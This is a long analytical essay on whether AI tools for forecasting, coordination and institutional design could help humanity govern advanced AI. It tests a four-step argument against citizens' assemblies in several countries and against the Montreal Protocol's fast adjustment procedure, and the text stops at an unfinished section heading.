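# Can AI-assisted institutional design help humanity manage advanced AI risk?

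## The argument for improving institutions with AI, and what would count as enough

AI-assisted institutional design means using AI to invent, test or run the rules and procedures by which groups decide. An institution here is a lasting set of rules and bodies through which a group makes and enforces decisions, such as a parliament, a regulator or a treaty. This use of AI appeals to researchers who expect advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at or above human level. They worry that such systems will force hard choices on humanity, and they hope the same technology can help people choose well.

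Managing advanced AI risk requires collective decisions about how fast frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models of their time) may go, who checks their work, and who controls what they build. A company or country that holds back alone may lose ground to one that does not. Most of the institutions that would have to make these decisions developed to handle slower problems. They meet on fixed schedules, consult at length, and correct their mistakes over decades.

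William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain the mismatch in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. By their figures, the hardware available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold, so the number of AI workers the world could run grows some 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. If AI research effort ever matches human research effort and the trend holds, total research effort would rise sharply, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress could then arrive in under ten years. That is a large assumption, based on trends as they stood in early 2025, but even a much smaller speed-up would cause trouble.

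To illustrate the trouble, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The faster pace matters only because not everything speeds up with the technology. People still think and learn at their usual speed, and many political bodies have rigid schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "asymmetric acceleration" and compare it to living through the ordinary century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

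They think that waiting for very capable AI and asking it for advice would help with some problems but come too late for others, because agreements to share power and repairs to slow institutions are feasible only before such AI arrives. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, make a similar point about governments: a state that starts building capacity only once the risks and benefits are unmistakable has probably missed its chance to respond proportionately. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, draws on their essay and calls for institutions that exercise good judgement under uncertainty. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, objects that most work on governing AI concerns which rules to have, when law must also supply the infrastructure that produces and applies rules, such as a register of frontier models. None of these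 points establishes that AI should be used to improve institutions, which requires a further argument.

### Four steps

That argument, in its optimistic form, is a chain:

1. A tool works. It does, outside a demonstration, what its builders claim for it.
2. A body with power adopts it.
3. The body's decisions improve as a result.
4. All this happens before the choices that matter most.

A "tool" here can be a decision tool, which is a method or program that improves the information or reasoning behind a decision, such as a forecasting system. It can also be a procedure that needs no software, such as a citizens' assembly. Organisers pick residents by lot so that the assembly reflects the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds before deciding.

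The second step concerns uptake, meaning the extent to which those with power act on what a process or tool recommends. If a minister commissions a report and then shelves it, there is no uptake. The fourth step depends on response time, meaning the time between people recognising a problem and a decision about it taking effect. A reform that takes eight years may be fast for pensions policy but too slow to be useful for AI.

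Improving institutions with AI is enough only if all four steps succeed. A brilliant forecasting system does not help manage advanced AI if no government consults it, nor does a wise treaty that takes effect after the event it was meant to prevent. The chance that all four steps succeed can be much lower than the chance of any one. For illustration, if each step has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, assuming the earlier ones do, the chance that all four succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. A one-in-four chance of markedly better decisions about something this serious would justify a lot of work, but it would not justify neglecting other precautions.

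The third step is the easiest to overlook. Officials might adopt an excellent forecasting system and make no better decisions than before, because they disagreed about goals rather than facts. They might also make worse decisions by trusting the system on questions where it performs badly.

### What "better" means

Even the word "improve" in that third step hides a difficulty, since a collective choice can be better in at least three ways.

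People may make a decision with more accurate beliefs. This is the easiest kind of gain to measure, because researchers can compare people's forecasts with what happened.

Or the choice may be more legitimate, meaning that the people it binds, including those who wanted something else, have good reason to accept it. Legitimacy depends partly on who took part and whether they were heard. One strand of *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a handbook on AI and democratic decision-making, starts from the idea that good decisions come from public debate as well as from adding up preferences. On that view, if a machine perfectly predicted what voters would conclude and its prediction replaced their discussion, the conclusion would lose part of its value.

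Or the choice may have better results, such as fewer deaths, safer technology, or a war avoided. Most people ultimately care about this kind of improvement, but it is the hardest to establish because nobody can rerun history with the other decision.

A gain in one of these need not bring the others. A closed panel of experts may hold very accurate beliefs but have no standing to impose them, and a well-run assembly may reach a conclusion that everyone accepts but that rests on a factual mistake. Rost (2026) takes the first case to its extreme by imagining a superintelligent authority with bounded powers. He checks it against six conditions and finds structural failures on four: the conditions are legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (others can correct it), non-domination (nobody lives at its mercy), subsidiarity (decisions stay as local as possible) and resilience. The authority's superior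 ability does not make up for these failures. In Rost's analysis, they stem from the gap in ability between governor and governed, because theories of government have always assumed that the two are roughly comparable.

Outcomes also don't always reflect the quality of the reasoning behind them. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) compares humanity's present approach to AI with landing on an unknown planet and opening the airlock to see what happens. If there turned out to be air outside, the crew would be fine, but that wouldn't show they had chosen well. The same series concedes that a society with excellent tools for reasoning and coordination might still find the challenges insurmountable. So if a study finds more accurate forecasts or happier participants, separate evidence is still needed to show that these lead to safer outcomes.

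### Building the tools early

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make the general case for deliberate effort to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. They see rapid AI progress as the greatest driver of that risk, but they argue that three clusters of AI uses could reduce it.

The first cluster is epistemic applications, which help people see what is coming and judge what is true. Examples include AI forecasters and fact-checkers and, more speculatively, AI that helps people reason about moral questions. The second cluster is coordination-enabling applications, which help groups with different interests reach and keep agreements, for example through automated negotiation or inspection. The third is risk-targeted applications, which each address a specific danger, such as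 automated research into AI safety, stronger information security, and screening that stops people from ordering the ingredients of a pandemic virus. Only the first two clusters try to improve collective choice. The third could lower the risk even if institutions stayed the same, so it complements the other two but also competes with them for money and talent.

Markets have gaps and take time, so outside effort might bring some AI applications forward. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think companies will build most valuable applications not long after they become possible, and they find it hard to imagine anyone speeding up a key one by decades. Outside effort might bring a fashionable, profitable product forward by a few weeks or months, but the gain might be many months or even years for a product that few customers would pay for or few people have thought of.

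Those months matter because, when AI improves quickly, a short delay can separate quite different levels of ability. A small push may therefore be enough to bring protective capabilities into use before the dangerous ones they are meant to counter. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list several ways to speed up protective capabilities. People can collect specialised data, such as records of past errors in decision-making, or write benchmarks that let developers measure progress at negotiation. They can build scaffolding, the software around a general model that fits it to a particular task, or persuade whoever controls large amounts of computing power to devote some of it to protective applications. They can also remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as a bad interface, a lack of trust or an unprepared institution.

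They add that people can usually do this unilaterally, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require consensus. That is a real advantage, but it applies more to building a tool than to getting it adopted. Someone who builds a program for checking compliance with a treaty still needs others to adopt the treaty. Data, scaffolding and computing power affect whether a tool exists and works, and of the methods on the list, only removing obstacles deals directly with uptake, for example by building a trusted brand or preparing key institutions to adopt a tool quickly. So the essay makes a good case that the first step could come sooner, but offers much less support for the second and third. For those steps, its recommendation that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk make this their focus seems to rest more or less on trust.

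Qureshi (2025) makes the argument more cautiously in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She describes the field as immature and would like to see a few hundred people working in it. She also takes seriously the objections that companies may build the tools anyway, that work on them may hasten dangerous AI, and that people may misuse them. She guesses that harmful decisions come more often from misunderstanding and failed coordination than from malice, and that better tools would therefore prevent more harm than they enable.

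Her main example of delay is less convincing. She writes that scientists had proven the technology behind the mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, yet COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020. But no one could have made a vaccine against COVID-19 before the disease appeared. The example does show fairly well that a technology can go underused for years until an emergency creates demand for it, and with advanced AI the emergency may be what we need to avoid.

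Most of these tools improve the information or bargaining inside an institution without changing its rules. The most literal proposal for AI-assisted institutional design is "charter tech", in Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. Its main component is a program that would read a constitution, company charter or set of community norms and model who holds power, what incentives they face and how information flows between them. The program would use this model to forecast how the rules are likely to work in practice, search for ways to abuse them and suggest safer wording that keeps the framers' intent. The sketch proposes testing early versions on communities that change their rules often, such as open-source software projects, where one can compare the analysis with what happens next.

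The proposal is attractive, but it is still only an idea. The sketch acknowledges that a list of constitutional weaknesses would be as useful to someone planning a coup as to someone drafting an amendment, and it proposes distributing the technology widely in response. It also predicts that governments and diplomats will adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses because they have weaker commercial incentives. This delay is a problem because governments and diplomats are among those who most need the tools for decisions about advanced AI.

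### Superhuman governance, and the reply

*A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, goes further. Its author thinks AI could help organisations reach standards no human institution has met, such as 99.99 per cent reliability in not lying or taking bribes. Limited AI systems would monitor executives and politicians, flag misconduct and advise on decisions, but would not hold executive power.

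Part of the appeal is that AI might help with the old problem of overseeing the overseers. Few leaders would let another person watch them around the clock. An AI monitor might watch continuously but reveal only serious failures, and evaluators could test it beforehand more thoroughly than they can test a human inspector. The essayist then imagines a cycle in which regulators set strict standards of conduct that AI companies must meet before they may build more powerful systems. The companies use their own AI to meet the standards, regulators and auditors adopt the resulting tools, and the regulators revise the standards based on what they learn.

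The percentages deserve some suspicion because it is unclear whether 99.99 per cent refers to statements, decisions or days in office. The essayist concedes that benchmarks for organisational governance would be hard to set. The cycle also needs a regulator with the authority and courage to start it, so the plan requires a fair amount of good governance from the outset.

Readers raised other difficulties in the comments. One warned that an opaque system would remove accountability, because nobody can question a neural network about its motives, and that a corrupt official could hide behind an apparently fair algorithm. Another argued that politicians need some room for small deceptions to broker compromises, and that a monitor might wreck an international agreement by exposing a harmless deception. A third pointed out that rulers currently need thousands of officials to carry out their policies,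 which stops some terrible ideas, and that automating the officials would remove that check. The essayist answered that the proposal was to assist people and leave them in charge, which addresses the first worry better than the third.

The reply that matters most for the four-step chain was about adoption. A commenter observed that several of these improvements are already possible in some form, but organisations do not use them. Even a basic practice like attaching probabilities to easily checked predictions is very hard to establish among an organisation's leaders. In the commenter's view, the main obstacles are therefore more political and bureaucratic than technological, and reformers must first give influential people inside the organisation a reason to care. The commenter allowed one exception, which is that explosive growth driven by AI might displace the large, slow organisations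 themselves.

The essayist agreed that outside pressure, perhaps through regulation, looked critical, but disputed the evidence. Well-run companies do adopt methods that help them perform, the essayist argued, so they may neglect probabilities only because probabilities are not much use to a chief executive. In that case, better tools would find buyers. This is a fair point about performance, which is all the essayist claimed, but it does not carry over to oversight, where the person who must approve the purchase is the person the tool will watch. Another commenter had spent six months on a similar product. His team had tried pitching it to senior executives as a way to align the managers below them, but even then people "weren't really that excited". One start-up's trouble with sales is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if the bureaucratic objection were right.

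Pessimists also raise broader objections. Some say that institutions move too slowly, so even a well-designed reform would arrive after AI developers had made the decisive choices. Others say that powerful people often already know the wiser course but lack the will to take it, so better advice would not help. Still others object that tools for reasoning and agreement serve bad ends as readily as good ones, since cartels and plotters also need to coordinate. And some fear that, while reformers are still running pilots, AI will weaken existing institutions by replacing the officials, judges and journalists who now restrain those in power.

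## Citizens' assemblies in British Columbia, Iceland, Ireland and France

Citizens' assemblies are a good first test of the four-step chain. They need no new technology, governments have used them on real questions for more than twenty years, and anyone can check whether the recommendations became law. They are also relevant to the complaint that powerful people lack the will to act, because governments have often set them up when politicians were unwilling to settle a question themselves.

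### The procedure, step by step

Most assemblies go through roughly the same stages. *Making Every Vote Count*, by the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform (2004), describes them in detail. The Canadian province's government created the assembly in April 2003 and asked it whether to keep or replace the system for electing the provincial legislature.

In the first stage, selection, the province's election agency took 200 random names from the voters' list in each of 79 electoral districts, half men and half women, and grouped them by age. Staff eventually sent 23,034 letters. Of the recipients, 1,715 said they were interested and 964 came to a selection meeting, where those who were eligible and willing put their names in a hat. Staff drew one man and one woman for each district. They then noticed that none of the 158 members came from the province's First Nations, so the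 government changed the rules and staff drew two more members from the Aboriginal people who had attended, bringing the total to 161 including the chair.

A lottery of this kind stops parties and ministers from filling the assembly with their supporters. It does not produce a perfectly representative sample of the public, because only about 7 per cent of the people who were sent letters replied positively. People willing to spend most weekends in a year studying voting systems probably differ from the rest of the public in ways that quotas for age, sex and district can't correct.

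The members then spent six weekends, from January to March 2004, learning how electoral systems work from two political scientists. After each lecture they split into 12 groups, each with a graduate student to guide the discussion. Some researchers now want an AI mediator to share that job. British Columbia then added public hearings, a stage that many assemblies skip. Members held 50 hearings, where 383 people gave presentations to audiences totalling about 3,000, and they received 1,603 written submissions. The submissions overwhelmingly favoured a new system, but they are weak evidence of public support because people who are content with a voting system seldom write in about it.

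The members deliberated through the autumn. They had settled on three values (proportional results, effective local representation and more choice for voters), and they designed two complete systems to judge against them. One was mixed-member proportional, which combines local seats with seats that bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of the vote. The other was the single transferable vote (STV), in which each district elects several members and voters rank the candidates. If a voter's favourite has no chance of winning, or has more votes than needed, the vote moves to the voter's next choice.

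On 23 October 2004 the members preferred STV by 123 votes to 31. The next day they voted 142 to 11 against keeping the existing system, first-past-the-post, in which the candidate with the most votes wins a district's only seat. They recommended STV by 146 to 7. In the last stage, the handover, the assembly issued its final report, on 10 December according to Elections BC, the election agency. After that, the members had no formal power over what happened.

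### British Columbia and the 60 per cent rule

The government had promised to hold a referendum on any change the assembly recommended, and it did so on 17 May 2005. For the result to be binding, the legislature required at least 60 per cent of valid votes in favour and a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. STV won a majority in 77 districts but only 57.69 per cent of the vote, so it failed (Elections BC, 2005, *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform*).

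A high threshold is defensible because a temporary majority should not be able to rewrite election rules easily. But the politicians who set this one held their seats under the system in question. In the 2001 provincial election, the governing party won 77 of the 79 seats with about 58 per cent of the vote. Almost the same share voted to change the system four years later, which was too little to meet the threshold.

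The government held a second referendum on STV in 2009 and paid for campaigns on both sides. Support fell to 39 per cent. Voters may have disliked the proposal once they had heard more about it, or the assembly's standing may have faded after five years. British Columbia still elects its legislature by first-past-the-post. Nobody can say whether STV would have led to better government there, so the only measurable improvements were in the assembly's members.

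### Iceland's unfinished constitution

Iceland's reformers were more ambitious and wanted a whole new constitution after the banking collapse of 2008. They used a lottery only for the preliminary stage, a consultative National Forum in 2010, which 950 randomly selected people attended, according to the P2P Foundation's *Icelandic Constitutional Council*. Voters then elected 25 people to draft the text, but in January 2011 the Supreme Court annulled the election because of flaws in how officials had run it. Parliament got round the ruling by offering the winners seats on an appointed Constitutional Council. One declined, and the candidate who had come 26th took the seat, according to the University of Iceland's *Sources on the constitution*.

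The Council worked in public from 6 April to 29 July 2011, publishing its minutes, broadcasting weekly sessions and inviting comments on social media, according to the University of Iceland's *The Constitutional Council (2011)*. All 25 members approved the draft. The Council also asked that the population vote on it before the Althing, Iceland's parliament, took its final decision.

In that vote, on 20 October 2012, about two-thirds of voters agreed that the draft should form the basis of a new constitution, but the result did not bind parliament. A parliamentary committee waited until 16 November, nearly 16 months after receiving the draft, to ask the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional lawyers, for an opinion, according to the commission's *Iceland*. The commission's working group visited Reykjavik in January 2013, with an election due that spring. Under the existing constitution,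 an amendment must pass two successive parliaments with an election in between. The outgoing parliament never passed the text, and the parties that won the election had little interest in reviving it.

Icelanders still argue about who was chosen to write the draft. In *Stóra Stjórnarskrármálið*, an opinion piece on the news site Vísir, Guðmundsdóttir (2026) objects that the drafters were mainly nationally known people and activists, and that they worked while the country was still in shock from the crash. A national election does favour people voters already know. A lottery would have avoided that problem, but it would not have made parliament more willing to adopt the draft.

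### Ireland's two successes and its defeat in 2024

Admirers of citizens' assemblies usually cite Ireland. The country can amend its constitution only by referendum, and the result binds the state, but the government and parliament decide which questions to put to voters.

Ireland's Convention on the Constitution first met in December 2012. Its 100 members were a chair, 66 citizens recruited at random by a polling company, and 33 politicians. In April 2013, 79 per cent of them voted to recommend same-sex marriage. The government agreed to hold a referendum, and on 22 May 2015 about 62 per cent of voters approved the change. The new marriage law took effect that November. The Convention's support did not guarantee that a proposal would pass, however. The same day they approved same-sex marriage, voters rejected, by 73 per cent to 27, the Convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents.

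A later Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 citizens and chaired by a judge, considered abortion. Since 1983 the constitution had given a foetus a right to life equal to the mother's. The assembly first met in October 2016 and voted in April 2017. Some 87 per cent of members opposed keeping the provision in full, and 64 per cent wanted abortion to be available without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. Many politicians found this startlingly liberal. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations and backed a limit of 12 weeks. In May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the ban, and legal services began in January 2019.

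In the exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote, so the assembly can't have persuaded many of them. It may have mattered more to nervous politicians, who learned that a cross-section of the public would support a liberal law after hearing the evidence. This seems more likely to me, but we can't know what would have happened without the assembly.

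Irish voters rejected two proposed constitutional amendments on 8 March 2024. In April 2021, an assembly on gender equality had recommended replacing a constitutional clause about women's duties in the home. Its members wanted the new text to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, both at home and in the wider community. The government's version committed the state only to "strive" to support care within families. Nearly all the larger parties backed it, but about 74 per cent of voters opposed it. About 68 per cent voted against a companion proposal to recognise families not based on marriage. Some opponents thought the care amendment too weak and others wanted no change at all, so we can't infer from the result how the assembly's own wording would have done.

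### France and the disputed count

President Emmanuel Macron set up the Citizens' Convention on Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had to propose ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They first met on 4 October 2019 and finished on 21 June 2020 with 149 proposals.

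Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. He rejected three within days and accepted the other 146. Ministries and parliament then spent over a year revising those, and the main result was the Climate and Resilience Law of August 2021. People disagree about how many proposals were adopted, because an official can count a weakened proposal as adopted even if a disappointed member considers it gutted. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half.

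In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up only about 10 per cent of the proposals unchanged. Ministers, who also counted partial measures, claimed most were under way. The members met again in early 2021 and gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken account of their work. A plan to write climate protection into the constitution, which would have needed a referendum, failed when the two houses of parliament could not agree on which verb to use.

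### How long it took

| Body | First meeting to recommendation | Recommendation to law |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, electoral reform | 9 months | Never; first referendum after 7 months |
| Iceland, new constitution | 4 months | Never; referendum after 15 months |
| Ireland, same-sex marriage | 4 months | 31 months |
| Ireland, abortion | 6 months | 20 months |
| Ireland, care clause | 15 months | Never; referendum after 35 months |
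| France, climate | 9 months | 14 months, in part |

The members worked quickly by political standards. Even the slowest group, which the pandemic interrupted, took 15 months. In every case that led to a law, the wait after the members delivered their proposals was longer than their deliberation. The table also understates response time because it starts at the first meeting. In September 2002, 32 months before the referendum, British Columbia's government had appointed an adviser to design its assembly. Irish campaigners had fought the abortion clause since 1983.

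These periods are long relative to how fast AI could advance. At the growth rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, the number of AI workers the world could run would rise roughly 200-fold in the 20 months between the Irish assembly's vote on abortion and the law. A government could cut some of the delay, but much of it was spent on drafting, committee hearings and campaigning, which also let the losing side make its case.

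### What deliberation does to the people who take part

An assembly can deliberate well without bringing about reform, so the quality of its deliberation has to be judged separately. For *When Citizens Decide* (2011), Patrick Fournier and colleagues surveyed members of the British Columbia assembly and similar assemblies in Ontario and the Netherlands as they worked. Members learned a great deal about electoral systems, and their final choices fitted the values they had come to think an electoral system should serve. The researchers found little sign that chairs or staff had steered them. This is strong evidence that ordinary people can master a dry, technical subject, but weaker evidence about the typical citizen, because few people answered the invitation letters.

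The best experimental evidence comes from a shorter event with a comparison group. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought a random sample of more than 500 registered American voters to a hotel in Texas for a long weekend. The voters read balanced briefing materials, talked in small groups with moderators, and questioned experts and politicians about five divisive issues, including immigration and health care. The comparison group answered the same surveys but stayed at home. Fishkin and colleagues (2021) reported that Republicans and Democrats who took part moved much closer together on policy, and came to dislike each other much less, than those who stayed at home. About a year later the participants still differed from the comparison group in how they voted, which the researchers attributed to greater political engagement.

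That design shows that the weekend changed people, but it can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of reading the briefing, since the people at home did neither. Agreement also doesn't make a conclusion correct. No fact about the world settles whether STV is the right system for British Columbia, so researchers there measured gains in knowledge and in how well members' votes fit their values. Of the three kinds of improvement that deliberation might bring, better-informed beliefs have decent evidence behind them, legitimacy has some, and better results have very little.

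The agenda also limits the value of a good discussion. British Columbia's terms of reference confined the members to how votes become seats. Many citizens told them that parties had too much control over nominations and the legislature, but the members deliberately left most of this alone because it was outside their mandate. Lang (2007), in *But Is It for Real?*, examined whether the assembly gave citizens real power and concluded that empowerment depends on both the institutional constraints around a process and how members' interests and arguments take shape during it.

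### Power and organised support

Some political scientists think assemblies have a deeper problem than limited mandates. People mostly form their political views and act on them as members of groups, such as parties, churches and unions. Because these groups last, their members learn to bargain and to accept losing today because they may win next time. An assembly of strangers dissolves after it reports, so its members have no lasting group in which to learn this, and no organisation remains to punish a politician who ignores the assembly. On this view, assemblies appeal to engineers and reformers partly because they seem to offer democracy without the struggle for power, and AI research that concentrates on making deliberation smoother repeats the mistake.

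The critics offer two examples of what they prefer. In the United States, doctors, patients and donor families argued over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys and reached a compromise that most of them could accept. This took a decade, longer than any of the assemblies. In Minnesota, a coalition called ISAIAH brings together mosques, churches, barbershops and child-care centres. The Supreme Court's 2022 ruling on abortion divided the coalition's members, but years of regular meetings had taught them to negotiate, and the coalition stayed together. In 2023 it helped to win a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority. Both efforts succeeded, but the critics admit that lasting groups can also go badly wrong, as some civic associations did in Weimar Germany.

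Defenders of assemblies can reply that the failures come from weak mandates, and that a binding commitment from the government should stop politicians from shelving an assembly's report. Participedia, an online reference work on public participation, contrasts British Columbia's assembly, which had a legal mandate and a referendum to follow, with the Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, which was independent of the British government and had no guarantee that anyone would carry out its recommendations.

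The national cases only partly support this reply. British Columbia's commitment guaranteed a vote on schedule, whereas Iceland's drafters had to wait for one and the French members never got one. But British Columbia's legislature chose the threshold, and a referendum also needs people to campaign for it. Macron's promise was personal and had no legal force, so nothing stopped his ministers from filtering the proposals. The Irish government held referendums on both marriage and abortion without having bound itself to do so.

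Ireland fits the critics' account better. Gay rights and women's groups had been organising for decades, and they ran large, disciplined campaigns for the referendums. A third of the Convention's members were politicians, who could explain its conclusions to their parties. Iceland's draft had public approval but no party strong or determined enough to force it through. The 2024 defeat is harder to explain this way, because nearly every large party supported the amendments, but their support was lukewarm and few people knocked on doors for them.

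A mandate can get an assembly's proposal considered, but the proposal usually needs organised support to become law. I would not put much weight on this pattern, because there are so few cases and Irish opinion on marriage had already moved a long way before the Convention met. Still, it suggests that a well-run assembly can't replace the work of building a coalition, which matters for AI because the frontier developers are already organised and the public mostly isn't.

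A more promising remedy may be to make assemblies permanent. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues (2025) point to the Paris Citizens' Assembly, a standing body whose members draft measures with the city's legislators. They credit this arrangement with more durable policy. The critics partly agree. They expect longer-lived assemblies to do better because their members would develop shared interests and loyalties that one-off assemblies lack. Publicity may help as well. In a chapter for the OECD, Chwalisz writes that the public can arguably hold decision makers to account for their response more easily if organisers have explained the process clearly before, during and after it.

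### The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience

The European Commission, the EU's executive, now routinely holds panels of this sort, though they are not binding. They grew out of the Conference on the Future of Europe, which gathered 800 citizens in 2021 and 2022, according to Missions Publiques' *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience*. The Commission's *Share your views and help shape EU policies* reports nine panels with about 1,300 participants.

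The latest panel considered how Europe's democracies can withstand threats and crises. According to the European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*, recruiters went door to door in random locations in all 27 member states, and 150 members were then drawn at random from those interested. *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky*, on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, lists three sessions: 18 to 20 September 2026 in Brussels, 16 to 18 October online, and 20 to 22 November in Brussels again. The panel took about two months from first meeting to recommendation, less than any of the national bodies. But its members had only three weekends to cover artificial intelligence, social media, civic education, inequality and preparation for crises, whereas British Columbia's members spent nearly a year on one question.

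They gave 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, The Brussels Times reported. They asked for lifelong learning and critical thinking, more transparent political decisions, safer online spaces, and solidarity between generations and social groups. *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*, in Calea Europeană, adds that the members want people to be able to recognise manipulation and to benefit from new technology while its risks are managed. Few governments would object to any of these aims, which also makes the recommendations hard to enforce.

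The Commission intends to use the proposals to add to the European Democracy Shield, its policy framework of November 2025, according to The Brussels Times. Handing over the proposals creates no new rules, iDNES.cz notes. A few weeks before the final session, the member states' governments had called for more inclusive citizen participation and asked the Commission to ensure "appropriate follow-up", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for citizen re-engagement to combat declining trust in democracy*. The Commission and the governments have received the panel politely, but nobody has promised a vote on its proposals and no movement is campaigning for them. It is too early to say how many of the 23 recommendations will lead to anything. It is also unclear who would have to listen to a global assembly on AI, as some have proposed.

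## The ozone treaty and the control of nuclear technology

Unlike citizens' assemblies, which can only advise, governments can bind themselves by treaty. They have done so to control ozone-destroying chemicals and nuclear fission, two technologies that threatened people everywhere. The ozone agreement is about as close to complete success as international politics gets, while the nuclear agreements have a mixed record. Researchers who want international bodies for AI often start from one or the other, so it matters how much of each result came from good design and how much from favourable circumstances.

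### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In June 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland argued that ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine, and that each chlorine atom destroys many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone screens out most of the sun's harmful radiation, so losing it means more skin cancer, more cataracts and poorer crops.

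Nobody had yet observed damage to the ozone layer when the United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s. The issue then faded. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and further talks but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

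On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which took effect on 1 January 1989. Richer countries had to freeze their production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and later halve them. Governments acted on strong suspicion rather than proof, since scientists announced the measurements that firmly tied the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine only after the signing. Even so, it took fourteen and a half years from the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone, and a little over three and a half years from the discovery of the hole, for a limit to take effect.

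The ozone treaty worked because its members kept tightening it. Halving CFC production would not have saved the ozone layer, because the gases last for decades and would have kept accumulating.

### How the parties tightened it

Changing a treaty is usually slow because a change binds only the countries that ratify it, or formally approve it at home. Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol* gives the parties a quicker method, called an adjustment, which requires no ratification and applies to chemicals the treaty already covers. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus and, as a last resort, can decide by a two-thirds majority. Under a clause reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision binds every party, including any that opposed it, normally six months after the United Nations sends out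 notice.

The parties used this power almost at once. At a meeting in London in 1990 they replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996. They adopted the London adjustments on 29 June 1990, and the changes took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Another set, adopted on 7 December 1995, also took effect after about eight months, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

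The London meeting also added new chemicals to the treaty, which required an ordinary amendment that governments had to ratify. That took more than two years, until August 1992. The same governments had agreed to both changes at the same meeting, so most of the difference in speed probably comes from the procedure. This is some of the cleanest evidence that institutional design can affect speed.

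The power to tighten limits quickly is of little use if the parties can't agree on the facts, so the treaty requires them to base adjustments on expert assessments, which they commission at least every four years. One standing panel covers atmospheric science, another the effects of ozone loss, and a third technology and costs. The technology panel draws many of its experts from companies that make or use the chemicals. These experts have a conflict of interest, but they also know which uses have a workable alternative. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives the technical assessments much of the credit for the treaty's success, because they repeatedly showed that industry could make deeper cuts than governments had assumed.

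The treaty used trade limits to discourage countries from staying out. Without them, a country could have refused to join, attracted the factories that other countries were closing, and exported CFCs to everyone else. The treaty therefore banned members from importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later from exporting to them, unless the non-member could show that it was following the rules. The more countries joined, the more markets and suppliers an outsider lost. The economist Scott Barrett regards the threat of trade limits as central to the treaty's wide membership, and governments seldom had to carry it out.

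The last feature was financial help for poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem but were about to buy many refrigerators. The original treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. An Executive Committee manages the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after both held out for financial help.

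The fund is also where the parties now follow their experts least. The technology panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported. At a November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year package was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Evidently, the parties can respect the panels and still not follow their advice when it is expensive.

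### What happened to the ozone layer

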